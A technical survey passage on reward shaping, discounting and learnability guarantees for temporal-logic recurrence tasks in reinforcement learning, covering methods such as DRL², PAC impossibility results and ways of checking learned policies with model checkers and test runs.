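For the automaton from the previous section, with its accepting loop 3 → 1 → 2 → 3 and its other loop 1 → 2 → 0 → 1, a natural potential is minus the number of transitions still needed to reach the accepting state 3. If the automaton has no other transitions, this gives 0 for state 3, −1 for state 2, −2 for state 1 and −3 for state 0. Suppose that every transition takes one step:

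| Transition | Extra reward without γ | Extra reward with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 → 1 | −2 | −1.98 |
| 2 → 0 | −2 | −1.97 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| whole accepting loop | 0 | 0.03 |
| whole loop through 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The agent loses 2 when it leaves the accepting state and the next round begins. Removing this penalty, which can look like a punishment for success, would give the agent more reward for rounds that start farther from acceptance. Suppose a short loop is certain to succeed and starts each round 2 transitions from acceptance, while a long loop succeeds with probability 0.6 and starts each round 10 transitions away. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit and no penalty, a round is worth 3 on the short loop and 11 on the long one. Under visit-based discounting, the long loop then scores more than twice as much as the short one, because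 0.6 · 11 = 6.6.

In the last column, both loops have a positive sum per lap, but this gives the robot no advantage under ordinary discounting, because the later rewards in each lap count for less. A robot that starts in state 1 receives a total of exactly 2 on either loop.

### When the discounts do not match

Visit-based discounting removes the discount between accepting visits. If the designer keeps γ below 1 in the shaping term, the sum no longer cancels. On a loop without accepting visits, every extra reward counts in full, and each potential appears once multiplied by γ and once by −1. A lap therefore pays

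(γ − 1) · (sum of the potentials on the loop).

Suppose two states have potentials −2 and −1, and γ is 0.99. The step up gives a reward of 0.99 · (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the step down gives 0.99 · (−2) + 1 = −0.98. Each lap of one step up and one step down therefore adds 0.03, and the total grows without limit. After 3,334 laps it exceeds 100, the most a satisfying run can get from its accepting visits.

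The agent receives reward even when it stands still, and it receives more the farther it is from acceptance. The reward is 0.02 per step in a state with potential −2 and 0.1 per step in a state ten transitions from acceptance.

Positive potentials reverse the sign, so shaping subtracts reward at every step. Suppose all states have potential 1 except a failure state with potential 0, and a round of the task takes 200 steps. Each round then earns 1 for the accepting visit and loses 2 through shaping, so a run that satisfies the formula scores roughly −100. A run that enters the failure state loses 1 on entry and nothing afterwards, so a perfect learner would choose to enter it.

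Average-reward learning has the same problem if the designer leaves γ in the shaping term. The two-state loop would then add 0.015 to the average reward per step.

The opposite mismatch, where the objective discounts at every step but the shaping term does not, does limited damage. The extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) plus a weighted average of the potentials the run visits later. This favours staying in states with high potential, but the gain can never exceed the highest potential.

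### Using the same discount in both places

The remedy is to let the shaping term use the same state-dependent discount as the objective. Let d(s) be γ if s is accepting and 1 otherwise, and let

F = d(s)Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward for step n, counted from 0, has the weight Dₙ = d(s₀) · d(s₁) ⋯ d(sₙ₋₁), with D₀ = 1. Its contribution to the return is

Dₙ · (d(sₙ)Φ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(sₙ)) = Dₙ₊₁Φ(sₙ₊₁) − DₙΦ(sₙ).

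The next step's contribution subtracts the first term, so the sum telescopes as before to DₙΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. On the two-state loop, the agent now gains 1 going up and loses 1 going down.

The term DₙΦ(sₙ) needs more care than under ordinary discounting, because Dₙ shrinks only at accepting visits:

| Run | Total extra reward |
|---|---|
| infinitely many accepting visits | −Φ(s₀) |
| k accepting visits, then stays at potential φ | γᵏφ − Φ(s₀) |
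| no accepting visits, stays at potential φ | φ − Φ(s₀) |
| no accepting visits, circles forever | never settles, but stays bounded |

A failing run can thus keep part of the potential of the state where it ends. Matching the discounts prevents unlimited reward farming, but it does not by itself preserve the ranking of policies.

Shaping cannot raise any other policy above one with the best satisfaction probability if the designer allows no potential above 0 and sets the potential to exactly 0 wherever success has become impossible. A satisfying run then receives −Φ(s₀) from shaping, and a failing run receives at most that. A policy with the best satisfaction probability receives exactly −Φ(s₀) on every run, because its runs fail only where success has become impossible.

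The designer can find failure states in the automaton but may not know about dead ends in the building. This hardly matters if the potentials are small. When they range from −3 to 0 and γ is 0.99, the remaining error is at most 0.03 on a scale where certain success is worth 1, and it shrinks as γ approaches 1.

### Advice for tasks with an average reward

Jiang and colleagues extended shaping from discounted return to average reward. Their temporal-logic formula is advice about how to do a task, not the task itself. For example, a cleaning robot that earns rewards for finding rubbish is advised to "always keep the human in view", because rubbish tends to appear near people. The robot may ignore the advice if it finds more rubbish by doing so.

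Their potential depends on the state and the action. It has a constant value C for every pair from which the robot is certain to be able to keep following the advice, and a lower value for all others, such as minus the distance to the nearest safe state. The extra reward is

F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ for the original task.

For the optimal policy, which always takes a*, the sum telescopes and the average reward does not change, but for other policies the terms do not cancel. Suppose a task has one state, where the recommended action is the best one and has potential 1, and another action has potential −1. An agent that always takes the other action earns an extra 1 − (−1) = 2 at every step.

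Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting the value estimates before the agent chooses actions, rather than looking for the policy with the highest shaped reward. Their learner estimates each action's value under the shaped rewards, then adds Φ(s, a). They prove that this gives the original value if the estimate is correct. A designer who runs a standard average-reward algorithm on the shaped rewards without this correction would lose the guarantee. If the potential depends only on the state, the sum cancels for every policy and no correction is necessary.

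They tested the method on continuing tasks and compared it with unshaped learning and with shielding, which blocks any action that could break the advice:

- In the cleaning task, when rubbish appeared only in the kitchen and the advice was to stay there, shielding and shaping both learned much faster than the baseline. When rubbish also appeared in the corridor, the shielded robot never discovered it, while the shaped robot learned to sweep there too.
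- In a task where a cart has to balance a pole within 2.4 units of the centre, unshaped learning failed to keep the cart in range in most trials. Both other methods did much better. When the advice gave the limit as 2 instead of 2.4, shaping earned a higher average reward than shielding.
- In a six-by-six grid with a reward of 100 at one cell, the advice was to move only down or right. After the experimenters added a wall that made this advice wrong in places, shaping still learned faster than the baseline, but shielding failed to reach the best average.

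The curves for the cleaning and grid tasks average 100 runs each, so their results are unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the tasks requires an agent to satisfy a recurrence formula. If the task were GF a, shaping for the average reward would stop the agent from farming progress rewards, but a fast, risky loop could still score higher than a safe, slow one.

### The automaton as a small reward process

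Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, do use potentials for recurrence tasks, in combination with eventual discounting. Their method, DRL², was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It calculates the potentials instead of counting transitions:

1. It assigns a probability to every transition between automaton states, as if the automaton moved at random.
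2. It gives the automaton's states the rewards and discount factors of eventual discounting. The automaton is then a Markov reward process, a decision process without choices.
3. It solves the Bellman equation of this small process and uses the value of each automaton state as its potential.

DRL² starts by treating all transitions that the automaton allows from a state as equally likely, and adjusts these probabilities as the agent gathers experience. If the probabilities came only from observed transitions, an agent that had never reached an accepting state would find a value of 0 everywhere. The equal starting probabilities have the weight of 1,000 observations per automaton state in the tabular experiments and 100,000 in the continuous ones.

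Suppose a farming robot has to weed two fields in turn and keep out of a third. From state 0, the automaton can stay, move to state 1, or fail. From state 1, it can stay, move to the accepting state 2, or fail. From state 2, it can return to state 0 or fail. If the options in each state are equally likely and γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.29, 0.57 and 1.14 for states 0, 1 and 2, and 0 for failure. The robot gains 0.29 for the first field and 0.57 for the second, then loses 0.86 when the next round begins.

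If the automaton has no failure state, the random process is certain to keep reaching acceptance, so every state has the value 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and the potentials give the agent no guidance. Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary failure state that can be reached from any other state. The agent never observes a move to it, so the estimated probability of that move falls towards 0 during training. When they left this state out, their method did no better than learning without any exploration aid.

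### What the consistency result covers

Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it if its accumulated discount shrinks to 0. This condition is very strong because the discount shrinks to 0 only on runs with infinitely many accepting visits. The policy must therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1, and any such policy is already optimal under eventual discounting. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail in random environments with a failure state.

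Their potentials are positive, so a failing run can profit from the place where it stops. As the agent learns to avoid failure, the potentials can rise from about 1 towards 100. Suppose the robot waits forever in a non-accepting state with potential 90. The table compares its score with two alternatives for the three scaling factors that Bagatella and colleagues tried. It leaves out the starting potential, which is the same for all:

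| Scaling factor | Waits forever | Succeeds with probability 0.5 | Succeeds with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 900 | 50 | 100 |

With a factor of 1, waiting scores higher than a policy that succeeds half the time, and with a factor of 10 it scores higher than one that always succeeds. Bagatella and colleagues used a factor of 0.1 in tabular tasks and 10 in continuous ones. Their continuous experiments probably avoided the problem because the strong starting assumption keeps potentials low for a long time. Subtracting 100 from every potential would not fully solve the problem, because a run that fails through no fault of the agent would then end at −100 instead of 0.

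The same leftover term also makes the method useful early on. There is no discounting before the first accepting visit, so the agent's total reward depends only on how far it has progressed through the automaton.

As printed, the formula for the extra reward uses the discount of the state the agent enters, while the formula for the return uses the discount of the state it leaves. The potentials cancel under either convention if both formulas use the same one. Mixing the conventions lowers a satisfying run's return by the difference in potential between the accepting state and the state that follows it, which is less than 1 in the farming example.

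The potentials also change, because DRL² updates them every 2,000 steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. If the agent enters a state when the state's potential is 2 and leaves after an update has lowered it to 1, the agent gains 2 on entry and loses only 1 on exit. The two terms still cancel if the program stores the potential on entry and subtracts that same value on exit.

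### Results with DRL²

Bagatella and colleagues compared DRL² with unshaped learning, Voloshin and colleagues' relabelling of past experience, and a potential based on how rarely the agent has visited each automaton state. They ran ten seeds per method. Most of their tasks end, but two kinds are endless. In one, an agent on a grid has to repeatedly visit two, three or four zones in order without entering the centre. In the other, a simulated two-legged robot has to keep doing front flips, which the formula expresses as a repeating sequence of body angles.

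DRL² performed about as well as the best alternative on easy tasks and learned faster on harder ones, where the agent rarely reaches acceptance by chance. Relabelling caught up with DRL² when the experimenters moved the zones of a sequential task closer to the start. DRL² gives extra rewards only when the automaton changes state, so it doesn't help if even the first change is very rare.

The grid results do not test the theory directly, since Bagatella and colleagues left eventual discounting out of their tabular learner. They did so because the agent behaved almost at random under strict eventual discounting, due to the tie between acting and waiting described earlier. Episodes lasted 70 steps and the score counted discounted accepting visits, so the experiments also do not show how often the policies would keep making accepting visits forever.

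### Two potentials in RECREG

*RECREG* compares two variants, and both are potentials, including the one it calls "cycle-based". The task is also different, because the automaton accepts when the agent has broken a safety rule, and a backup policy learns to minimise the cost of doing so. The "automated" potential is high near a violation and is computed by solving a small decision process over the automaton. The "cycle-based" potential is the number of transitions needed to return to the automaton's starting state.

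Only the cycle-based version made learning more stable, so the choice of potential mattered. Exact cancellation preserves the ranking of policies, but it doesn't ensure that a learner finds the best one. The evidence is limited to learning curves from one grid with 225 cells. The paper also reports 22 automaton states in the ablation but 4 for the same rule in the description of the environment.

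The discounts do not match either, because the backup policy trains with eventual discounting while the formula for its shaped cost uses a constant γ. At γ = 0.99, each step spent waiting in a safe state with potential 5 lowers the total cost by 0.05, without limit. The agent would therefore benefit from staying near a violation under the automated potential, or far from the starting state under the cycle-based one. *RECREG* does not test whether this contributed to the instability.

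### Rewards that adapt to failure

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng) also measures an automaton state's distance to acceptance, but it rewards moves closer to acceptance without penalizing moves away. To stop the agent from repeating a cycle to collect the same reward, it gives no reward for a transition if the automaton could later return to the state it left.

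Without a penalty, an agent may prefer to stop halfway. In their example, a robot has to collect two flags in 25 steps, and γ is 0.9. One policy collects a single flag at step 10 and earns 0.39, while another collects both, at steps 16 and 20, and earns only 0.34. When too few episodes succeed, they raise the distances of the states where the agent gets stuck. An increase of 100 raises the reward for the last flag from 1 to 101, so the second policy earns 13.85. A reward for finishing, combined with a potential that returns to 0 at the end of each episode, would have ranked the two policies correctly from the start.

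Kwon and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates, the policy with the highest return makes the best possible progress through the automaton. This guarantee applies to tasks that a run can complete in finite time, with episodes of limited length. It covers how far a policy can get, but not its probability of getting there.

The method doesn't extend to endless tasks. On an accepting loop, the automaton can always return to the state it has just left, so no transition in the loop earns a reward. An agent would therefore receive guidance only until it reached the loop.

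## What can be guaranteed, and how to check a learned policy

Most guarantees for recurrence tasks hold only if a parameter is close enough to 1. For example, Hahn and colleagues proved that every finite process has a high enough ζ, the chance that a run continues after an accepting visit. But the designer has to choose ζ without knowing the process.

### Why no fixed setting is safe

In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a path that succeeds with probability 0.5 and the fragile loop, where it is certain to break down eventually. The risk of a breakdown after each accepting visit was 1 in 1,000 there, but here it can be any probability q above 0.

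In Hahn and colleagues' target method, the fragile loop scores (1 − ζ)/(1 − (1 − q)ζ). This is more than 0.5 whenever q is below (1 − ζ)/ζ:

| ζ | The robot prefers the fragile loop if the risk per visit is below |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 99 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 9,999 |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 999,999 |

Any fixed ζ is therefore unsafe if breakdowns are rare enough. The designer could choose a safe value if the breakdown probability q were known, but the robot needs about 1/q visits on average to see one breakdown.

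Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the thresholds for ζ and for Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors depend on the transition probabilities. In practice, designers pick a large default value. Kazemi and colleagues note that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1, so designers can't pick an extreme value.

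### Rewards that cannot work in every process

A better-designed reward might avoid the threshold. Alur and colleagues look for a way to translate a formula into a reward without using the transition probabilities. They require that, whatever those probabilities are, every policy with the highest score also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

They prove that no discounted reward can do this, even for the simple task F b ("eventually reach b"). Suppose one route reaches b on the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. Another leads to a waiting room, where a door to b opens with a small probability at each step, so the robot is certain to get through eventually. With a reward of 1 for reaching b, the discounted returns are:

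| γ | Risky route | Door opens 1 time in 1,000 | Door opens 1 time in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.999999 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

For each γ, a slow enough door makes the robot choose the risky route. The proof also covers all other discounted rewards, even those that depend on the whole history. Any suitable reward must rank reaching b at once above waiting forever, by some margin. But discounting makes a very long wait score almost the same as an endless one, so a risky route that is nearly certain to succeed scores higher than the slow, certain one.

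Average reward solves the problem for F b. If the robot earns 1 at every step after reaching b, its average reward equals its satisfaction probability. For GF b, however, Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels works in every process. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the run and gives rewards according to its current state.

Such a machine must give runs with b at every step a higher average than runs without b. Because it has finitely many cycles, this difference can't be arbitrarily small. A run with b once every million steps satisfies GF b, but its average may be barely higher than that of a run without b. A route that is almost certain to reach a place with b at every step then scores higher than this run, although it sometimes fails to get there. This extends Hahn and colleagues' average-reward counterexample to every label-based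 reward machine.

### Limits on what samples can reveal

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) consider all learning algorithms, whether or not they use rewards. They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best.

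The algorithm must achieve this in every finite process. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also allow the algorithm to sample any action in any state and the learned policy to use memory.

An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "a holds now and at the next step" meets this condition, but F a, G a and GF a do not.

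For GF a, the proof leads to two processes that are hard to tell apart. In both, the robot starts in a room with the label a and has two actions. Each action keeps it there with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action takes the robot to a region where a always holds, and the other takes it to a region where a never holds again. The processes differ only in which action leads to which region.

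Until the robot leaves the first room, it makes an accepting visit at every step, whichever action it takes. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and without seeing one the algorithm can only guess. The number of samples must therefore be at least

log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples for p = 0.1, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. No fixed number is enough for every p.

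Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on a pair of processes like these, where the task was to reach one region. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety tasks such as G b. Repeating an action forever succeeds with probability 1 if the action always keeps the robot safe, but with probability 0 if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. A tiny error in an estimated probability can therefore change which policy is best. Discounted returns change continuously with the transition probabilities, which is why PAC algorithms exist for them.

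These results rule out a guarantee based on a number of samples fixed in advance, but they don't rule out an algorithm that is eventually right. In the two-process example, a robot that keeps trying will see an exit with probability 1, and it can choose correctly from then on. The designer can't know beforehand how long this will take.

The results are also compatible with PAC guarantees for the reward with a fixed ζ or γ. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such relaxed objectives are PAC-learnable. With such a guarantee, the designer would know that the policy is nearly optimal for the reward, but not whether the parameter is close enough to 1 for the policy to be nearly optimal for the formula as well.

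One way to avoid the theorem is to set a weaker requirement. For example, the building's owner could require visits to both rooms in every 50 steps for the first 10,000 steps. This task is PAC-learnable because it has a fixed end.

### Using a known recurrence time

Extra knowledge about the process also makes PAC guarantees possible. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the ε-recurrence time. For a fixed policy, this is the smallest number of steps T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some recurrent class twice. For a process, it is the largest such time among all positional policies.

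On the fragile loop, the robot reaches its permanent behaviour only when it breaks down, so T depends on the risk of a breakdown per lap. With ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 laps if that risk is 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million laps if it is 1 in a million.

Given T, their algorithm, ω-PAC, works as follows:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats an action as known after k tries.
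2. It builds a model from the observed frequencies. In this model, every unknown action leads to certain success.
3. It computes the policy with the highest satisfaction probability in the model and follows it for T steps from the start.
4. It updates the model and repeats, until it knows every action in all the states that the policy can reach within T steps.

The optimistic assumption in step 2 encourages the agent to try unknown actions. The algorithm doesn't reward accepting visits, so the agent gains no reward by looping where they are frequent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best possible, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

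In one experiment, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, which guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary.

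A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit from the number of states |S| and the smallest positive transition probability p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This limit can be extremely loose. On the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

### Average reward with a finite memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward machine can work for every LTL formula if it also reads the environment's states and actions. Alur and colleagues had left this question open.

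They first show why the reward needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, and it can either stay at home or drive to the station and back. Every successful run ends with the car staying at home forever. If the reward depends only on the current transition, the average reward of such a run is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves gets the same average, so no choice of reward values can distinguish it from one that succeeds.

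Adding the automaton's state to the reward's input helps, but the designer still has to decide what to reward. Giving 1 for every step inside an accepting end component can give full reward to a policy that fails the task. Suppose the task is GF a and the robot can wait in a corridor or visit room A. The corridor and the room form an accepting end component, so the robot would earn the full reward by waiting in the corridor forever.

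The reward machine prevents this by committing the agent to a route. Within the accepting end components, it selects smaller end components with only one action per state. An agent that enters one of these and follows its actions is certain to satisfy the formula. It earns a reward of 1 at every step until it takes a different action, and nothing from then on.

With the reward machine, how often accepting visits occur no longer matters. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe loop and a faster one that it reaches with probability 0.6. A reward of 1 per accepting visit gives an average reward of 0.5 for the safe loop and 0.6 for the faster one. With the reward machine, the safe loop has the higher average, at 1 compared with 0.6.

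A policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability. For every policy, there is one whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

This version of the machine requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, the machine also has to store every transition seen so far and revise its routes when a new one appears. Its size then grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. With 50, it might have to store any of about 10¹⁵ different sets of transitions.

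To learn from these rewards, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. Stage k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an allowed error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every learned policy is optimal. The designer does not need to know the threshold for the discount factor because the algorithm eventually passes it, but the algorithm does not indicate when it has done so. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the method has no implementation.

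### Learning without resets

Kazemi and colleagues use average reward more practically by restricting both the formulas and the environments. Their method covers absolute liveness formulas, which are satisfiable formulas φ that are equivalent to F φ. If a sequence satisfies such a formula, it still does after any finite prefix is added to it. F a, GF a and FG a are examples.

The patrol formula does not, because a single early visit to room C violates it. A designer could put F in front of the whole formula, but the robot could then enter room C any finite number of times before it started to satisfy the original formula.

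The main convergence result applies to environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any failure. In these environments, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the task is either 0 or 1. Kazemi and colleagues also extend the result to some environments where not all states can reach each other.

The product can still contain one-way moves, because a limit-deterministic automaton never returns from its final part to its initial part. Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward machine that keeps all product states reachable from one another, so the agent can learn in a single uninterrupted run. Their method converged in tests where earlier ones failed because of one-way moves. The method can also maximise a second, ordinary reward among the policies that are best for the formula.

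### Results on recurrence and reachability from 2025 and 2026

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, calculate how many samples a recurrence task needs when the learner can sample any action in any state. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each action in each state. B is an upper limit on the expected time before a run settles, and p is a lower limit on certain positive transition probabilities.

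If B = 100 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 40,000. The first term adds only 1,000 if p is 0.001, but a million if p is 0.000001. Wagner and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/p. Their algorithm first identifies the regions where the agent can stay forever, and a rare transition can determine whether a region qualifies.

A task can also include a second recurrence requirement with a minimum probability. For example, a robot might have to serve its locations with the highest possible probability while returning to its charger forever with probability at least 0.9. One extra bit of memory to record which of the two targets the robot visited last is enough, if the robot can also choose at random between two policies at the start.

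Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm is for reachability, the task of reaching a target once. At stage k, its guess for the smallest transition probability, its allowed error and its failure probability are all 1/2ᵏ. Suppose the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the best policy beats every non-optimal policy by at least 0.01. The allowed error is small enough from stage 7 and the guess is low enough from stage 10, so the chance that any stage from 10 onwards returns a non-optimal policy is at most 1 in 512. A user who doesn't know the smallest transition probability and the margin between policies can't tell that stage 10 is late enough.

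*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, an undiscounted Q-learning algorithm that converges without estimating transition probabilities. Quasar fixes the value at 1 for targets and at 0 for states where the run has failed. It converges to the true probabilities of reaching a target if the agent must eventually reach one of these two kinds of state. This assumption excludes the waiting loops that give the undiscounted Bellman equation several solutions. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version of Quasar found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier model-based method.

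Both papers on reachability describe it as the basis for learning all LTL tasks, but translating those tasks into reachability is difficult when the process is unknown. With Hahn and colleagues' target method, the designer must again choose ζ. The alternative is to treat every product state from which success is certain as a target, but finding these states requires knowing which transitions are possible. Quasar also requires this knowledge when a process breaks its assumption, because the designer must first merge each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state.

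### Why a count of accepting visits is not enough

If a method is right only eventually, the designer still has to check the trained policy. Many experiments count accepting visits in test episodes, but in the corridor with two rooms, "always A" gets a higher count than alternating.

The next table adds two failures that are harder to spot. One robot neglects room B only after completing a round, and another takes the shortcut, with its 1 in 100 chance of a breakdown on each trip to B. The tests last 1,200 steps, and the figures for the shortcut are averages:

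| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B | Total visits | Steps since last completed round | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alternate by the long route | 100 | 100 | 200 | 5 | 1 |
| always A | 600 | 0 | 600 | no round completed | 0 |
| one round, then always A | 595 | 1 | 596 | 1,193 | 0 |
| alternate by the shortcut | 95 | 94 | 189 | about 820 | 0 |

The two robots that neglect room B look best by total visits, and the robot that takes the shortcut looks almost as good as the only one that satisfies the formula. In shorter tests of 200 steps, the shortcut robot would average about 79 visits, compared with about 33 for the long route.

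### Exact checks with a model

If the designer has a finite model of the environment, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the satisfaction probability of a positional policy on the product:

1. It combines the policy with the product, which gives a Markov chain.
2. It finds the chain's recurrent classes with a graph search.
3. It marks a class as accepting if the class contains a transition from every accepting set.
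4. It solves a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching an accepting class.

This check does not depend on how often accepting visits occur. It also detects failures that tests may miss. If the fragile loop has a 1 in a million chance of breaking down on each lap, a test of a million laps has a 37% chance of ending without a breakdown. The model checker finds that the only recurrent class is the broken state, so the satisfaction probability is exactly 0.

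*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) is a tool for testing rewards in this way. It combines learning algorithms with a model checker and reads the model and the automaton from files in standard formats. Perez and colleagues, who built ω-PAC inside it, note that it can also compute an optimal policy for the model. A designer can therefore compare the learned policy with the optimal one to see whether a low satisfaction probability is avoidable.

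Shao and Kwiatkowska used the PRISM model checker to compute the exact probability that their learned policies satisfy the task. They note that earlier work usually inspected the learned values or compared rewards, which makes it hard to tune parameters such as γ. In their test with an unreliable gate, the exact check showed that an accepting-frontier method failed to converge to the best policy, which they attribute to the method's lack of an optimality guarantee.

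The learner doesn't need access to the model, so a designer can use this check to compare model-free algorithms in simulation. But the result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model omits a one-in-a-million breakdown, the calculated satisfaction probability may be 1 when the true value is 0.

### Tests without a model

Without a model, the designer has to rely on test runs, and should turn off learning and exploration before running them. A robot that is still learning might switch rooms just because its estimates keep changing.

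Counting visits to each accepting set separately shows whether a policy neglects a room. In the corridor, the "always A" policy visits A 600 times and never visits B, but you can't see this from the total. The smallest of the separate counts is a better summary than their sum.

The time between completed rounds shows whether the behaviour continues, and would reveal an agent that completes one round and then turns back, as one of Shah and colleagues' baselines did. In a finite process with a positional policy, the gaps between rounds should settle into a stable pattern once the run enters an accepting recurrent class, so a final gap much longer than the earlier ones is a warning sign. For example, the robot that breaks down on the shortcut completes a round every four steps and then none for the rest of the test.

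Rare failures require longer tests. If the risk per lap is q, the robot needs about 3/q laps to have a 95% chance of failing at least once. A test of 3,000 laps without a failure is good evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000, but not against a risk of 1 in 100,000. Running 30 tests of 100 laps gives similar evidence if the risk is the same on every lap, but it misses failures that occur only after lap 100, such as those from wear.

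If the designer knows the recurrence time T of the learned policy, test runs can also provide an estimate with a guarantee. Perez and colleagues describe a method that records every transition in a run of T steps as a graph, finds the group of states in which the run has settled, and checks whether this group meets the acceptance condition. The estimate is the share of runs that pass.

With ε = 0.05, 738 runs are enough to estimate the true satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The method would reject "always A" in every run, because its final group contains no visit to B. It would accept the fragile loop if T were too short for a breakdown to occur. In a continuous environment, the robot may never return to exactly the same state, so the designer would first have to group similar states.
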